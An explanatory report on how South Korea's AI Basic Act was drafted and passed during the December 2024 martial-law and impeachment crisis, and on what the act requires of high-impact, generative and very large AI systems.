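# The passage of South Korea's AI Basic Act in December 2024, during the impeachment of Yoon Suk Yeol

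## Where did the AI Basic Act come from, and how did 19 bills become one?

On 26 December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The act, in full the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, combines state support for the AI industry with duties for companies whose systems could seriously affect people. Twelve days earlier, the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law.

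Yoon belonged to the People Power Party, but that year the main opposition, the Democratic Party, held the majority in the single-chamber Assembly. It could pass a bill without the People Power Party's votes, but the president could then veto it. The two parties therefore had to agree on any law they both wanted in force.

A member's bill goes first to a subcommittee and then to the full committee for its subject, in this case the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science and ICT Committee). When several bills cover the same subject, the committee can replace them with one new bill, called a committee alternative. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee then reviews the bill, the full Assembly votes, and the bill goes to the government, where the president has 15 days to return it. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) has no vote, but it promoted the AI bill for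 years and now enforces the act.

### The earlier attempts, 2019 to 2024

Accounts of the act's origin start at different dates because they start with different bills. The earliest bill was the Act on the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry, which Kim Kyung-jin, then an independent member of the National Assembly, introduced in November 2019. It was mostly about government plans and support. In a 2020 opinion on the bill, the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, urged that any such law include general principles on human dignity and discrimination, as Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. The commission cited an Amazon screening tool that had marked down women applying for jobs, and an American sentencing system that rated Black defendants as up to 77% more likely than others to commit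 future violent crimes. Kim's bill lapsed when the 20th Assembly's term ended in May 2020.

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) starts its count two months later. Its press release on the final vote cites more than four years of discussion since a first bill in July 2020, early in the 21st Assembly, and leaves out Kim's bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* (2025) dates the first comprehensive bill, the Bill on Fostering Artificial Intelligence and Creating a Foundation of Trust, to 2021. *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'*, in the Seoul business daily Asia Economy, gives December 2022. That is two months before seven pending bills were merged into one, so the date probably belongs to one of the last of the seven.

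The merged bill of February 2023 matters more than any of these, because most of what followed resembles it. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) describes its central idea, "high-risk domain" AI, which covered four groups of uses:

- systems that judge or score people in ways that weigh on their rights and obligations
- systems that public agencies use for decisions affecting citizens
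- biometric analysis for investigations and arrests
- systems in energy, drinking water, public health, medical devices, nuclear facilities and traffic

Businesses working in these fields had to tell users that such AI was in operation and take steps to make it trustworthy and safe.

The bill also rested on a principle known in Korea as "permit first, regulate later", under which companies could develop and release AI without prior approval and the state would step in afterwards if harm appeared. Civic groups criticized the clause until lawmakers removed it. In July 2023 the Human Rights Commission went further, asking for the bill to be brought closer to the European Union's AI Act, with a longer list of high-risk fields, regulation before release, orders to suspend dangerous systems, human rights impact assessments, and stronger rights and remedies for people subject to AI decisions.

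Sources give different reasons for this bill's failure. Asia Economy's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'* attributes it to the dispute over "permit first". Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, told Andrews in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* that worries about generative AI and deepfakes had held the bill up. The Future of Privacy Forum points to the general election of April 2024. These explanations are compatible, but the dispute over "permit first" cannot explain the whole delay, because members had already deleted that clause. MSIT was still pressing for passage that April at a meeting covered in Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*, where some participants argued that a country with its own AI industry needed a different framework from Europe's. There was talk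 of a deal in May, but none was reached, and the bill expired with the Assembly on 29 May 2024. The law firm Lee & Ko, in *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), counts nine AI bills that lapsed that day.

### The 19 bills

Members of the 22nd Assembly, which opened on 30 May 2024, started again at once. There were six bills by August, ten by late September and eleven at the end of October. The committee eventually merged 19, so on these counts the last eight arrived in the three weeks or so before the subcommittee voted. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a client note on the act's passage, sorts the lead sponsors by side:

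| Origin | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|
| People Power Party (5) | Jung Jeom-sig, Ahn Cheol-soo, Kim Sung-won, Bae Jun-young, Jung Hee-yong |
| Opposition (12) | Cho In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Kwon Chil-seung, Han Min-soo, Hwang Hee, Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young, Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young, Choi Min-hee |
| Joint (2) | Cho Seung-rae, Lee In-seon |

The bills only partly fit the usual account, given in The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), that the People Power Party wanted to promote the industry and the Democratic Party wanted safety rules. *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a joint opinion issued on 31 October by four civic organisations (the lawyers' group Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy), compares the eleven AI bills then pending clause by clause.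 Eight of them, from both sides of the house, listed much the same high-risk fields and imposed much the same duties on operators. The list is close to that of February 2023. "Permit first" had come back in two bills, one from each side (Kim Sung-won's and Kim Woo-young's). Five bills placed a national AI committee under the president and five under the prime minister, and each group included bills from both sides.

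Merging the 19 bills was probably easier than it might seem, since many were variants of one text, though a few differed in substance.

Jung Jeom-sig's, from the People Power Party, is the closest to the final act. Even the Korean title is the same, except that the act adds the word for "basic". Jung's Article 28 listed six things that operators of high-risk AI must do:

1. run a risk management plan
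2. keep documents showing what they have done
3. explain results as far as is technically possible
4. protect users
5. keep the system under human supervision
6. carry out whatever else the national AI committee decides

Shin & Kim's summary of the act's Article 34 lists the same six. Although Jung's bill came from the side with the more pro-industry reputation, it was also the only one of the eleven with a safety duty for very large generative models. If the total computation used to train a model exceeded a threshold the government would set by decree, the provider would have had to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and set up a system for monitoring and responding to incidents. This duty became Article 32, which applies to large AI systems generally, not just generative ones. The four civic groups had asked for roughly that change.

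Kwon Chil-seung, a Democratic Party member and former minister for small businesses and startups, wrote the only one of the eleven bills that provided for a list of forbidden AI. Article 21 prohibited the development and use of AI that gravely infringes or threatens human dignity, peace and safety, and left the government to specify these systems by decree. The bill itself set out the exceptions. After deliberation by the national AI committee, forbidden AI could still be used to search for missing children and crime victims, to prevent terrorist attacks and other imminent threats to life, to answer investigators' requests, or to catch criminals. Kwon compared AI to a kitchen knife, telling Asia Economy that the law prohibits stabbing people but does not control the making of knives.

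Hwang Hee's AI Liability Bill would have given users of high-risk AI the right to an explanation, to object or refuse, and to request the relevant records. If a company refused, it could have faced an official order. The bill also proposed a committee to mediate disputes and set separate duties for those who develop AI and those who use it to provide a service. The act distinguishes between the same two kinds of AI business operator, as Ahn's and Kwon's bills had done. Shin & Kim's summary of the act lists duties to notify users and prepare explanations, but no right to refuse.

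Two other opposition bills contributed less to the act. Cho In-cheol, who represents a district of Gwangju, wanted support for AI clusters and demonstration sites, and had in mind the cluster that his city had been building since 2020. He claims in Asia Economy's *Jo Incheol* (the paper's spelling of his name) to have laid the foundation for the merged bill. That is hard to judge because so many of the texts overlap, but Article 23 of the act does let the government designate AI clusters. Shin & Kim do not list Cho's proposed emergency stop for AI products among the act's duties. Lee Hoon-ki proposed impact assessments, but would have required operators only to make an effort to carry them out. Article 35 contains the same provision for operators that use high-impact AI.

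### From the hearing to the committee's vote

The Science and ICT Committee held its public hearing on 24 September 2024. Bae Kyung-hoon, who headed LG's AI research institute, advised members to set minimal standards and amend them as public debate went on. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the act to contain principles common to all sectors, with specific rules set elsewhere. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy insisted on effective enforcement. Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun answered questions for MSIT. The chair, Choi Min-hee of the Democratic Party, urged members to combine the bills. She later sponsored one of the 19 herself.

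Most of the advice favoured a short act that left the detail for later, and MSIT agreed. According to the four civic groups, the ministry argued that AI was still at an early stage and that penalties would need a social consensus first. The groups replied that this argument could apply to any clause in the bill. They saw no reason to rush the law through when nearly all the pending versions set no penalty for operators that neglected their high-risk duties.

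On 13 November, the policy chiefs of the two parties agreed to pass an AI Basic Act, and eight days later the subcommittee adopted a single draft. At the same sitting, it passed a bill to abolish the law on mobile phone subsidies. The governing party complained about new rules for manufacturers in an accompanying amendment, but Asia Economy reports no such complaint about the AI draft.

The draft no longer included a ban on certain AI uses. Asia Economy attributes this to the industry's concern about excessive regulation. Three weeks earlier, the civic groups had argued for keeping a ban. The EU forbids certain uses, among them social scoring and face databases scraped from the internet, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The groups argued that if a ban comes after companies have built such systems, the companies resist it, and it wastes investment that an early ban would have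 steered elsewhere. But they also disliked Kwon's version, because it wrote broad exceptions into the law and let the government decide which uses to forbid.

Probably no one in the Assembly fought hard for the ban. The six other opposition bills pending in October did not include one. Kwon himself had said in August that uncertainty was a greater danger to the industry than an imperfect law, and that the Assembly should settle on something reasonable and revise it quickly. A party that wanted an act before the end of the year could drop the ban without giving up much of what its own members had proposed.

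The merged bill also renamed its main category "high-impact" AI. Nearly all the earlier bills had used "high-risk domain" AI, and Kwon's and Hwang's had used "high-risk" AI. Neither Asia Economy nor Shin & Kim gives a reason for the change, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The word "impact" may have come from the earlier bills, most of which defined high-risk fields as those where AI may have a "significant impact" on life, physical safety and basic rights. It also sounds milder than "risk", which would have suited an industry worried about regulation. The definition changed as well. The civic groups had objected to "high-risk domain" because a harmless system is not dangerous merely because it is used in a hospital. Under the act, a system must both fall within a listed field and be capable of a significant effect or danger, which meets that objection whether or not the drafters had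 it in mind.

The list of fields grew when the bills were merged. The groups had complained that the eleven bills left out education, but the list in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school. This item came from either one of the eight later bills or the committee.

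The merged bill also gave MSIT the power to investigate suspected breaches, which was a more contentious addition. When the bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee in December, Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected that this power had not been in the original text. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* recounts that Minister Yoo Sang-im spoke for the bill there. The merged bill included no duty to disclose training data. Kim Woo-young's bill would have made developers of high-risk foundation models report such information, and a culture ministry official was still asking for a list of training data at the December meeting.

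On 26 November the full Science and ICT Committee unanimously approved the draft. It also decided not to send the 19 original bills to the full Assembly, so only the committee alternative went forward (DataGuidance, *South Korea*, 2024). Choonsik Yoo wrote that day, in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (2024), that the committee had not disclosed the details and that foundation models such as those of OpenAI and Google would probably fall outside the law. The text in fact included Article 32, whose threshold had yet to be set. Yoon declared martial law a week after the committee's vote.

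## How did the act become law during the martial-law and impeachment crisis?

When Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, the AI Basic Act still needed the approval of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, a vote of the full Assembly and the president's signature. Those steps took seven weeks, during which the president's powers passed from Yoon to Prime Minister Han Duck-soo and then to Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok.

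| Date | The crisis | The AI Basic Act | Who held the president's powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Yoon declares martial law | Awaits the Legislation and Judiciary Committee | Yoon |
| 14 December | The Assembly impeaches Yoon | | Han takes over |
| 17 December | | The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approves it | Han |
| 19 December | Han vetoes six opposition bills | | Han |
| 26 December | The opposition files a motion to impeach Han | The Assembly passes it | Han |
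| 27 December | The Assembly impeaches Han | | Choi takes over |
| 10 January | | The Assembly sends it to the government | Choi |
| 15 January | Investigators arrest Yoon | | Choi |
| 21 January | Choi vetoes a bill on AI textbooks | Choi promulgates it | Choi |

Martial law lasted six hours. Yoon sent hundreds of troops and police officers to the Assembly to block a vote on the decree, but many members got inside and voted it down unanimously, according to ABC News' *South Korea's acting leader vetoes opposition-sponsored bills, deepening political strife*. The Cabinet then had to lift martial law.

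The AI bill stalled. The next morning, Choonsik Yoo warned in *Renewed political gridlock in South Korea may affect AI law, platform rules* (2024) that the upheaval would hamper many bills. A week later, the same journalist called the country's AI ambitions an "early victim of political deadlock". Science and technology minister Yoo Sang-im was more hopeful, telling reporters on 11 December that the procedures were almost complete and that the act would soon be final once the Legislation and Judiciary Committee had dealt with it (*Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim*, Asia Business Daily, the English name of Asia Economy). The act passed later that month.

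Three days later the Assembly impeached Yoon. Under South Korean law, an impeached president keeps the title but loses the powers of office until the Constitutional Court decides whether to remove or reinstate him, and the prime minister acts in his place. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo was a career official whom Yoon had appointed.

### The debate of 17 December

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the bill on the first Tuesday after the impeachment. Asia Economy reports that members agreed the act should pass quickly but disagreed about its scope.

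Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party criticised Article 4(2). According to Asia Economy, the clause exempts AI developed or used for defence or national security from the whole act, and a presidential decree defines which systems qualify. Kim said that leaving the definition to a decree amounted to "broadly excluding everything". He pointed out that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during what he called the recent insurrection, and asked whether the exemption could cover that kind of use. He also asked whether the government had considered any other safeguard for such a situation, and suggested classifying defence AI as high-impact AI.

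Kim's objection holds even though his example does not show that anyone used AI to follow the lawmakers. A president who orders surveillance in the name of national security also heads the government that writes the decree, so the people with the most reason to want a wide exemption would set its limits.

Yoo answered that the bill should go ahead as a basic law and that new legislation could deal with defence "if necessary". When Kim pressed him on high-impact AI, he repeated that later bills should handle whatever needed a law of its own. This was in line with the advice at the September hearing. But Yoo did not promise a defence bill, and the act would exempt defence systems in the meantime.

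Park Jun-tae objected to adding Article 40, which gives MSIT the power to investigate, at the merger stage. He thought this was an undesirable way to legislate, but Asia Economy does not report him saying that MSIT should have no such power. Article 40 remained in the act and is titled "Fact-finding investigations" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English listing (2025).

The most awkward exchange was between two parts of the government. Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed the copyright bureau at the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, asked the committee to add a paragraph to the article on transparency. It would have required companies only to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI for creative work.

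Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called the request unacceptable. She said the act needed no new clause because it already deferred to other laws that made special provision for a matter. But this deference preserves a disclosure duty only if another law already imposes one, so a copyright holder who wanted the list would still need the Assembly to pass such a law.

Yoo then said that Han had settled the matter that morning, that the Culture Ministry's opinion had been dealt with, and that the official seemed not to have followed the proper hierarchy. Han had been acting president for three days. Prime ministers normally settle disputes between ministries, so he might well have done the same if Yoon had still been in power. Still, his role in keeping a disclosure duty out of the act is the clearest sign of his influence on it.

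The committee approved the bill the same morning. Companies were mostly pleased but wary. One industry official told Asia Business Daily, in *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, that there was little disagreement because the act covered only the basics, but that the industry would react badly if later policies turned into regulation. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI startup FortyTwoMaru, wanted the act passed quickly and copyright, portrait rights and the right to train on data discussed afterwards. Both in effect endorsed Yoo's approach. The newspaper expected the final vote on 30 December.

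### The vote of 26 December

It came four days sooner, on one of the most hostile days of the crisis.

The dispute that day was over three vacant seats on the nine-member Constitutional Court. Removing Yoon required the votes of six justices. Fortune's *South Korea's opposition prepares to impeach the country's acting president* (2024) explains that the court could proceed with its six remaining members, but a single dissent would then return him to office. The Assembly chooses the justices for the vacant seats, and the president formally appoints them. Han said on television that he would appoint nobody until the two parties agreed on the names, arguing that an acting president should refrain from using significant powers reserved for the president.

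Shortly afterwards the Assembly voted for the three nominees, and most People Power Party members boycotted the vote, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Democratic Party filed its motion to impeach Han, citing the appointments and his refusal to promulgate two bills for special investigations, one into martial law and one into graft allegations against Yoon's wife, Kim Keon Hee.

That afternoon, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions and 264 of its 300 members present. The opposition parties held 192 seats, so at least 68 of the votes in favour came from outside the opposition. Members of the governing party who had refused to vote on the justices took part in the vote on the act.

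The Assembly also repealed the law on mobile phone subsidies, through a bill that had advanced with the AI bill since the subcommittee stage. Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* lists several education bills passed at the same sitting. One strengthened teachers' authority, and others dealt with urban university campuses and private schools. Another reclassified AI digital textbooks, a flagship project of Yoon's government, from textbooks to "educational materials", which would let each principal decide whether to adopt them.

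On 27 December the Assembly impeached Han by 192 votes to none. The Assembly can impeach most officials by a simple majority, but impeaching a president takes two-thirds, or 200 votes, and no law specified which rule applied to an acting president. Speaker Woo Won-shik ruled that a simple majority was enough. OPB's *South Korea's opposition-controlled parliament votes to impeach acting president* (2024) describes People Power Party members boycotting the vote and gathering around his podium, shouting that it was invalid. Han was suspended at 5:19 p.m. that day, according to The Diplomat's *South Korean Acting President Han Duck-soo Impeached* (2024).

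The ruling on the vote threshold decided who would receive the AI act. Under the two-thirds rule, the motion to impeach Han would have fallen eight votes short, and the act would have gone to him. The ruling probably didn't affect whether the act became law, since Han's government had promoted the bill and he had intervened to keep its text unchanged.

### Promulgation, and the bill that Choi sent back

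Choi was next in line because he was deputy prime minister as well as finance minister. On 31 December he appointed two of the three justices, one recommended by each party, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Acting president appoints 2 Constitutional Court justices* (2024). He also vetoed the two bills for special investigations, so he seems to have believed that an acting president could do more than sign what the Assembly sent him.

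The Assembly did not send the AI act to the government until 10 January 2025, fifteen days after the vote. The transfer started the fifteen-day period for a veto. Kyoungsic Min, the privacy lawyer, told Andrews that he saw no reason for a veto when every party supported the law. MSIT seems to have thought the same. On 13 January, before the act was law, the ministry presented Choi with a work plan that included writing the act's detailed rules in the first half of the year.

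A veto would also have been futile. The Assembly can override one with two-thirds of the members voting, and the act's 260 votes were well over two-thirds of the entire house. On 19 December, Han had vetoed six opposition bills, four of them on state aid to farming and fisheries. The opposition had only 192 seats, so it could not override those vetoes without help from the governing party.

The Ministry of Science and ICT had said in December that the Cabinet would need to approve the act early in the new year. Choi held Cabinet meetings on 14 and 21 January, and the Cabinet very likely approved the act at one of them. He promulgated it on 21 January as Act No. 20676, six days after investigators arrested Yoon.

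On the same day, Choi vetoed the AI textbook amendment, which the Assembly had passed at the same sitting as the AI Basic Act. Asia Business Daily's *Choi Sang-mok Exercises Veto on 'Free High School National Funding'* reports that a week earlier he had said he would veto bills that breached the constitution, that went against the national interest and preparation for the future, or that the state could not reasonably carry out or afford.

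The Education Ministry argued that the amendment would bar schools from using any textbook built on "intelligent information technology" and would move the cost to parents, because free education covers only textbooks. It also thought the change unfair to publishers whose products had passed certification the year before, and disruptive to schools that had spent two years preparing to start in March. Opposition members of the Assembly's education committee called the veto unconstitutional and threatened to go to court, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbook 'Educational Materials' Law Vetoed*.

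Politics explains the different treatment at least as well as Choi's criteria do. The People Power Party had asked him to veto the textbook amendment, and because only the opposition supported it, it failed once he vetoed it. The Democratic Party passed an updated version in 2025, after becoming the governing party, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*. The AI Basic Act, by contrast, had the People Power Party's votes and had been a government project from the start. Choi's veto shows that he did not sign bills automatically, but it is little evidence of how closely he looked at the AI act, since nobody with influence over him was asking him to veto that one.

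### Did the crisis change the outcome?

The martial-law and impeachment crisis probably did not determine whether the act passed. The two parties had agreed on an act by 13 November, and both Science and ICT Committee votes took place at least a week before martial law. After the first vote, Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* already judged that the act was increasingly likely to pass within the year, and it did. The dates do not show whether the crisis affected the timing. Without it, the bill might have reached the floor a week or two earlier, or a dispute between the parties might have delayed it until January.

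Other bills give a rough comparison. On 5 December, Asia Business Daily's *'Dead Duck Black Hole' Economic Issues All Stop* said the martial-law crisis had blocked several bills that industry wanted, including support for semiconductor makers, an expansion of the power grid and a site for high-level radioactive waste. None of these three had passed by the end of the month. On 31 December, the same paper reported in *Talked about People's Livelihood, but* that the semiconductor bill had stalled because the People Power Party wanted to exempt highly paid researchers from the 52-hour limit on the working week and the Democratic Party refused. It added that bills without disagreement, including the AI Basic Act, had passed despite the strife.

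The crisis seems to have hindered bills that still needed bargaining more than those that did not. The comparison is loose, because a dispute over working hours could have held up the semiconductor bill in any month. The AI bill's timing may also have been lucky, since nobody can say how it would have fared if martial law had come three weeks earlier, before the parties had a common text.

The crisis may have let the act through with too little scrutiny. Byoung-il Oh is president of Jinbonet, one of the four civic groups behind the October opinion. Writing for APC, an international network of digital rights organisations, Oh complains that the reviewing subcommittee met only twice on a law with so many contentious issues. Oh writes that the act then passed under the banner of "cooperation for people's livelihood", with both parties siding with AI companies and no lawmaker fighting for citizens'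 safety and rights.

The number of meetings is a fair measure of haste, but martial law cannot have caused that haste, because the subcommittee had finished with the bill on 21 November and martial law was not declared until 3 December. Martial law cannot have prompted the exemption for defence and security either. Oh calls the exemption a "toxic clause" added late, but it was already in the text that the Science and ICT Committee approved in November.

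It is less clear whether the "livelihood" label reflects the crisis. After the impeachment, both parties had reason to show voters that they could still govern, and passing an AI law they had already agreed on was an easy way to do so. That may have helped bring the floor vote forward. However, cooperation on such bills ran through a council built around the two parties' policy chiefs, and the policy chiefs had struck the deal on the AI act in November, so the label fits that earlier deal equally well.

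Oh's remark about lawmakers is a little too sweeping, because Kim Yong-min did challenge the exemption, but the episode supports the larger complaint. The exemption was the part of the bill the crisis was most likely to change. Two weeks earlier, martial law had given its critics a vivid example of what a president might do in the name of security, with members of the Assembly as the targets. The committee still passed the bill that morning, and the exemption stayed in the act.

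Yoon's part in the act was mostly indirect. Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* notes that his government continued the industrial policy of his predecessor, Moon Jae-in, and in 2022 promised $786 million over five years for AI chips. His science ministry lobbied for the bill in two successive Assemblies. In September 2024 his government launched a National AI Committee chaired by the president, and Article 7 of the act gave the committee a legal basis. By the time the bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, Yoon could neither sign nor veto it.

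## What does the act require of high-impact, generative and very large AI systems?

More of the AI Basic Act's articles promote the AI industry than regulate it. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Sangchul Park (2026) classifies 16 of the 43 original articles as promoting the industry, 12 as regulating it, 10 as dealing mainly with public institutions and 5 as general provisions. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University who serves on the presidential AI committee and has argued for amending the act.

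Only six articles, 31 to 36, place duties on AI business operators. The other regulatory articles cover enforcement and softer matters such as ethical principles, voluntary ethics committees and help with certification. The articles on promotion are broader and provide for state support of research, training data, small firms, startups, AI clusters and data centres. The Assembly has since added three more of these articles. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's article list (2026), one helps with the cost of using AI products and two concern research institutes.

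The act also gives a legal basis to two existing bodies. The National AI Committee (Article 7) advises on national policy and can add to the duties for high-impact AI (Article 34). Most of its members come from outside government. It is now called the National AI Strategy Committee, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The AI Safety Institute (Article 12) studies the risks of AI and ways to protect people from them. The government set up the institute in November 2024, a month before the final vote, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

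### Which systems the act covers

Most duties under the act apply to high-impact AI, generative AI and systems above the compute threshold, and these categories can overlap. Operators of other AI must still check whether it counts as high-impact. AI used only for defence or national security is exempt.

The EU's AI Act sorts systems differently, into four levels of risk: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. It also has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists eight practices that the EU prohibits, including harmful manipulation, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. South Korea's act prohibits none, because the Assembly's committee dropped the proposed ban when it merged the bills.

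To count as high-impact AI, a system must be capable of significantly affecting, or endangering, human life, physical safety or basic rights, and it must be in use in one of the fields that Article 2 lists:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- the provision and running of health services
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
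- judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service or what they pay
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add further fields by decree.

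Suppose a firm sells a hiring tool that scores job applicants and writes rejection letters to those with low scores. Hiring is a listed field, and losing a job opportunity can significantly affect someone's rights, so the tool looks like high-impact AI under the act's wording. It is also generative AI because it writes the letters.

MSIT reads the definition more narrowly. Its January 2026 guideline covers hiring only when it is fully automated, and Park finds that the guideline leaves out most systems in which a person makes the final decision. The ministry has said that few uses currently qualify, apart from self-driving cars at level 4 or above, which need no human driver in the conditions they are designed for. If a recruiter reviews every rejection, the hiring tool is probably not high-impact AI. The rest of this example assumes that the employer lets the tool reject people without review.

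### Who has to comply

The act divides AI business operators into those that develop and provide AI and those that use another company's AI to provide a product or service. Under MSIT's guideline, an employer that uses a hiring tool does not belong to the second group, because a company using AI for its own internal work is not providing an AI product or service to anyone. The guideline classes the employer as a "user", a person or body that receives an AI product or service.

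Shin & Kim give similar examples. Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company that offers a writing service built on AI models, is an operator. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user and has no duties under the act.

In the hiring example, MSIT's reading has these results:

| Party | Status under the act | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that develops and sells the tool | Operator of both types | Owes the duties |
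| A startup that resells the tool unchanged | Operator that uses AI | Owes many of the same duties |
| The employer | User | Receives the protection |
| The applicant | Affected person | Receives almost no direct protection |

The act therefore requires the developer to protect the employer but gives the employer no duties to the applicant. MSIT's guideline advises operators to consider affected persons, but most of the act's duties mention only users. Guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks the act's wording fits employers better than developers and resellers. If a court agreed, many of the duties would move to the employer.

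### Notice and labels

The first duty in Article 31 applies to operators that provide products or services using high-impact or generative AI. They must tell users in advance that the product or service runs on AI. The enforcement decree, which the government issued on 21 January 2026, allows the notice to appear in a contract, a manual, packaging, an on-screen message or a sign in a shop. The developer of the hiring tool could meet this duty with a line in its contract with the employer, and nobody has to tell the applicants.

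Operators must also label generative AI output. For content viewed inside the service, MSIT accepts a logo or a line of text on the screen. Content that leaves the service needs a mark that either people or machines can read. An operator that chooses a machine-readable mark, such as data embedded in the file, must also give at least one visible or audible notice.

The rejection letters leave the service, so the developer has to mark them. It could put a line at the top of each letter, where the applicant would see it, or embed the mark in the file and show a notice to the employer. In the second case, the applicant might never learn that AI wrote the letter. On MSIT's reading, the employer is not an operator, so it would not breach the act if it copied the text into its own email without the label.

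The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) waived the transparency duties where the use of AI was obvious or purely internal to a business. The internal-use exception could plausibly cover the scores, which only the employer sees, but probably not letters addressed to people outside the company.

The rule for deepfakes is stricter. When an operator provides artificial sound, images or video that are hard to tell from the real thing, it must make clear to users that AI generated them. People must be able to perceive the notice, so a machine-readable mark alone is not enough. Under the draft decree, operators were also to consider users' age and physical condition. For artistic or creative works, the operator may place the notice where it does not spoil the exhibition or enjoyment of the work.

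These duties cover only operators. Someone who makes a deepfake with a commercial tool and posts it online is a user, even if they remove the label. That person may face punishment under other laws, but not under Article 31.

### Very large systems

Article 32 covers AI systems that took an exceptional amount of computation to train. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations per second, would need just under four months to reach that total. MSIT chose the figure with American practice in mind, and California's law on frontier AI uses the same one.

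According to Park, the final decree adds two conditions to the computation requirement. The system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and its risks must have the potential to broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The operator of a system that meets all three conditions must manage risks throughout the system's life and monitor for incidents, duties that came from Jung Jeom-sig's bill, and must send MSIT the results.

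A draft of the ministry's detailed rules gave operators three months to report after confirmation that a system was covered, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Some models almost certainly exceed the compute threshold. Park cites March 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both figures are several times the threshold, though they come from outside the companies and Park calls such forecasts speculative. Newer flagship models have probably exceeded it too. No Korean model had done so when Park wrote.

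It is harder to say whether any model meets all three conditions. Park names no model that MSIT has confirmed as meeting them, and the two further conditions leave the ministry considerable discretion. The technology condition also shifts over time, so a model that was state of the art at release may fall outside Article 32 a year later, although its risks have not changed.

South Korean officials described the safety duty as a world first, and Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, wrote that no other country had formally set such requirements. The claim can only be true of countries, because California's frontier AI law had taken effect three weeks earlier.

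The developer of the hiring tool would probably have no duties under Article 32, because training a system to score applicants takes far less computation than the threshold. If the developer built its tool on a very large model from another company, the duties would most likely fall on that company.

### High-impact systems

Before providing an AI product or service, an operator must check whether it counts as high-impact AI (Article 33). If unsure, the operator may ask MSIT to decide, and the ministry may consult a committee of experts. The draft decree gave MSIT 30 days to answer, with one extension of up to 30 more, and required it to weigh the field of use and the severity and frequency of the risk, among other things. The developer of the hiring tool could decide without asking MSIT that the tool is not high-impact and start selling it, but MSIT might later disagree.

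Operators of high-impact AI must then take the measures in Article 34, which closely follow those in Jung Jeom-sig's bill. MSIT's draft decree and guideline give some idea of what they could involve for the hiring tool:

| Measure | What the developer might do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Make a team responsible for finding and correcting problems, such as lower scores for women |
| Explanation | Tell the employer which criteria produce the scores and outline the training data, as far as is technically feasible |
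| User protection | Monitor the tool after sale and act on the employer's feedback |
| Human oversight | Name a supervisor and build in a way to stop the tool |
| Records | Document the other four measures and keep the documents for five years |

The draft also required operators to publish the main points on their websites, leaving out trade secrets. If the developer met its duties, a reseller would count as having met them too. MSIT also made allowances for companies that already follow comparable rules. Under the final decree, makers of digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships can skip some or all of the measures if they comply with their own sector's law.

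Article 34 requires the developer to have a plan for explaining results, but MSIT interprets this as a duty to explain them to the employer. A rejected applicant cannot use the article to ask why their score was low.

The impact assessment in Article 35 comes closest to protecting that applicant. Operators providing products or services that use high-impact AI must "endeavor" to assess the effects on people's basic rights in advance. The draft decree listed seven things to include, among them the groups affected, the rights at stake, preventive measures, remedies for losses and plans for improvement. It gives an example close to the hiring tool, in which a company discriminates against job seekers by gender and so violates their right to equality.

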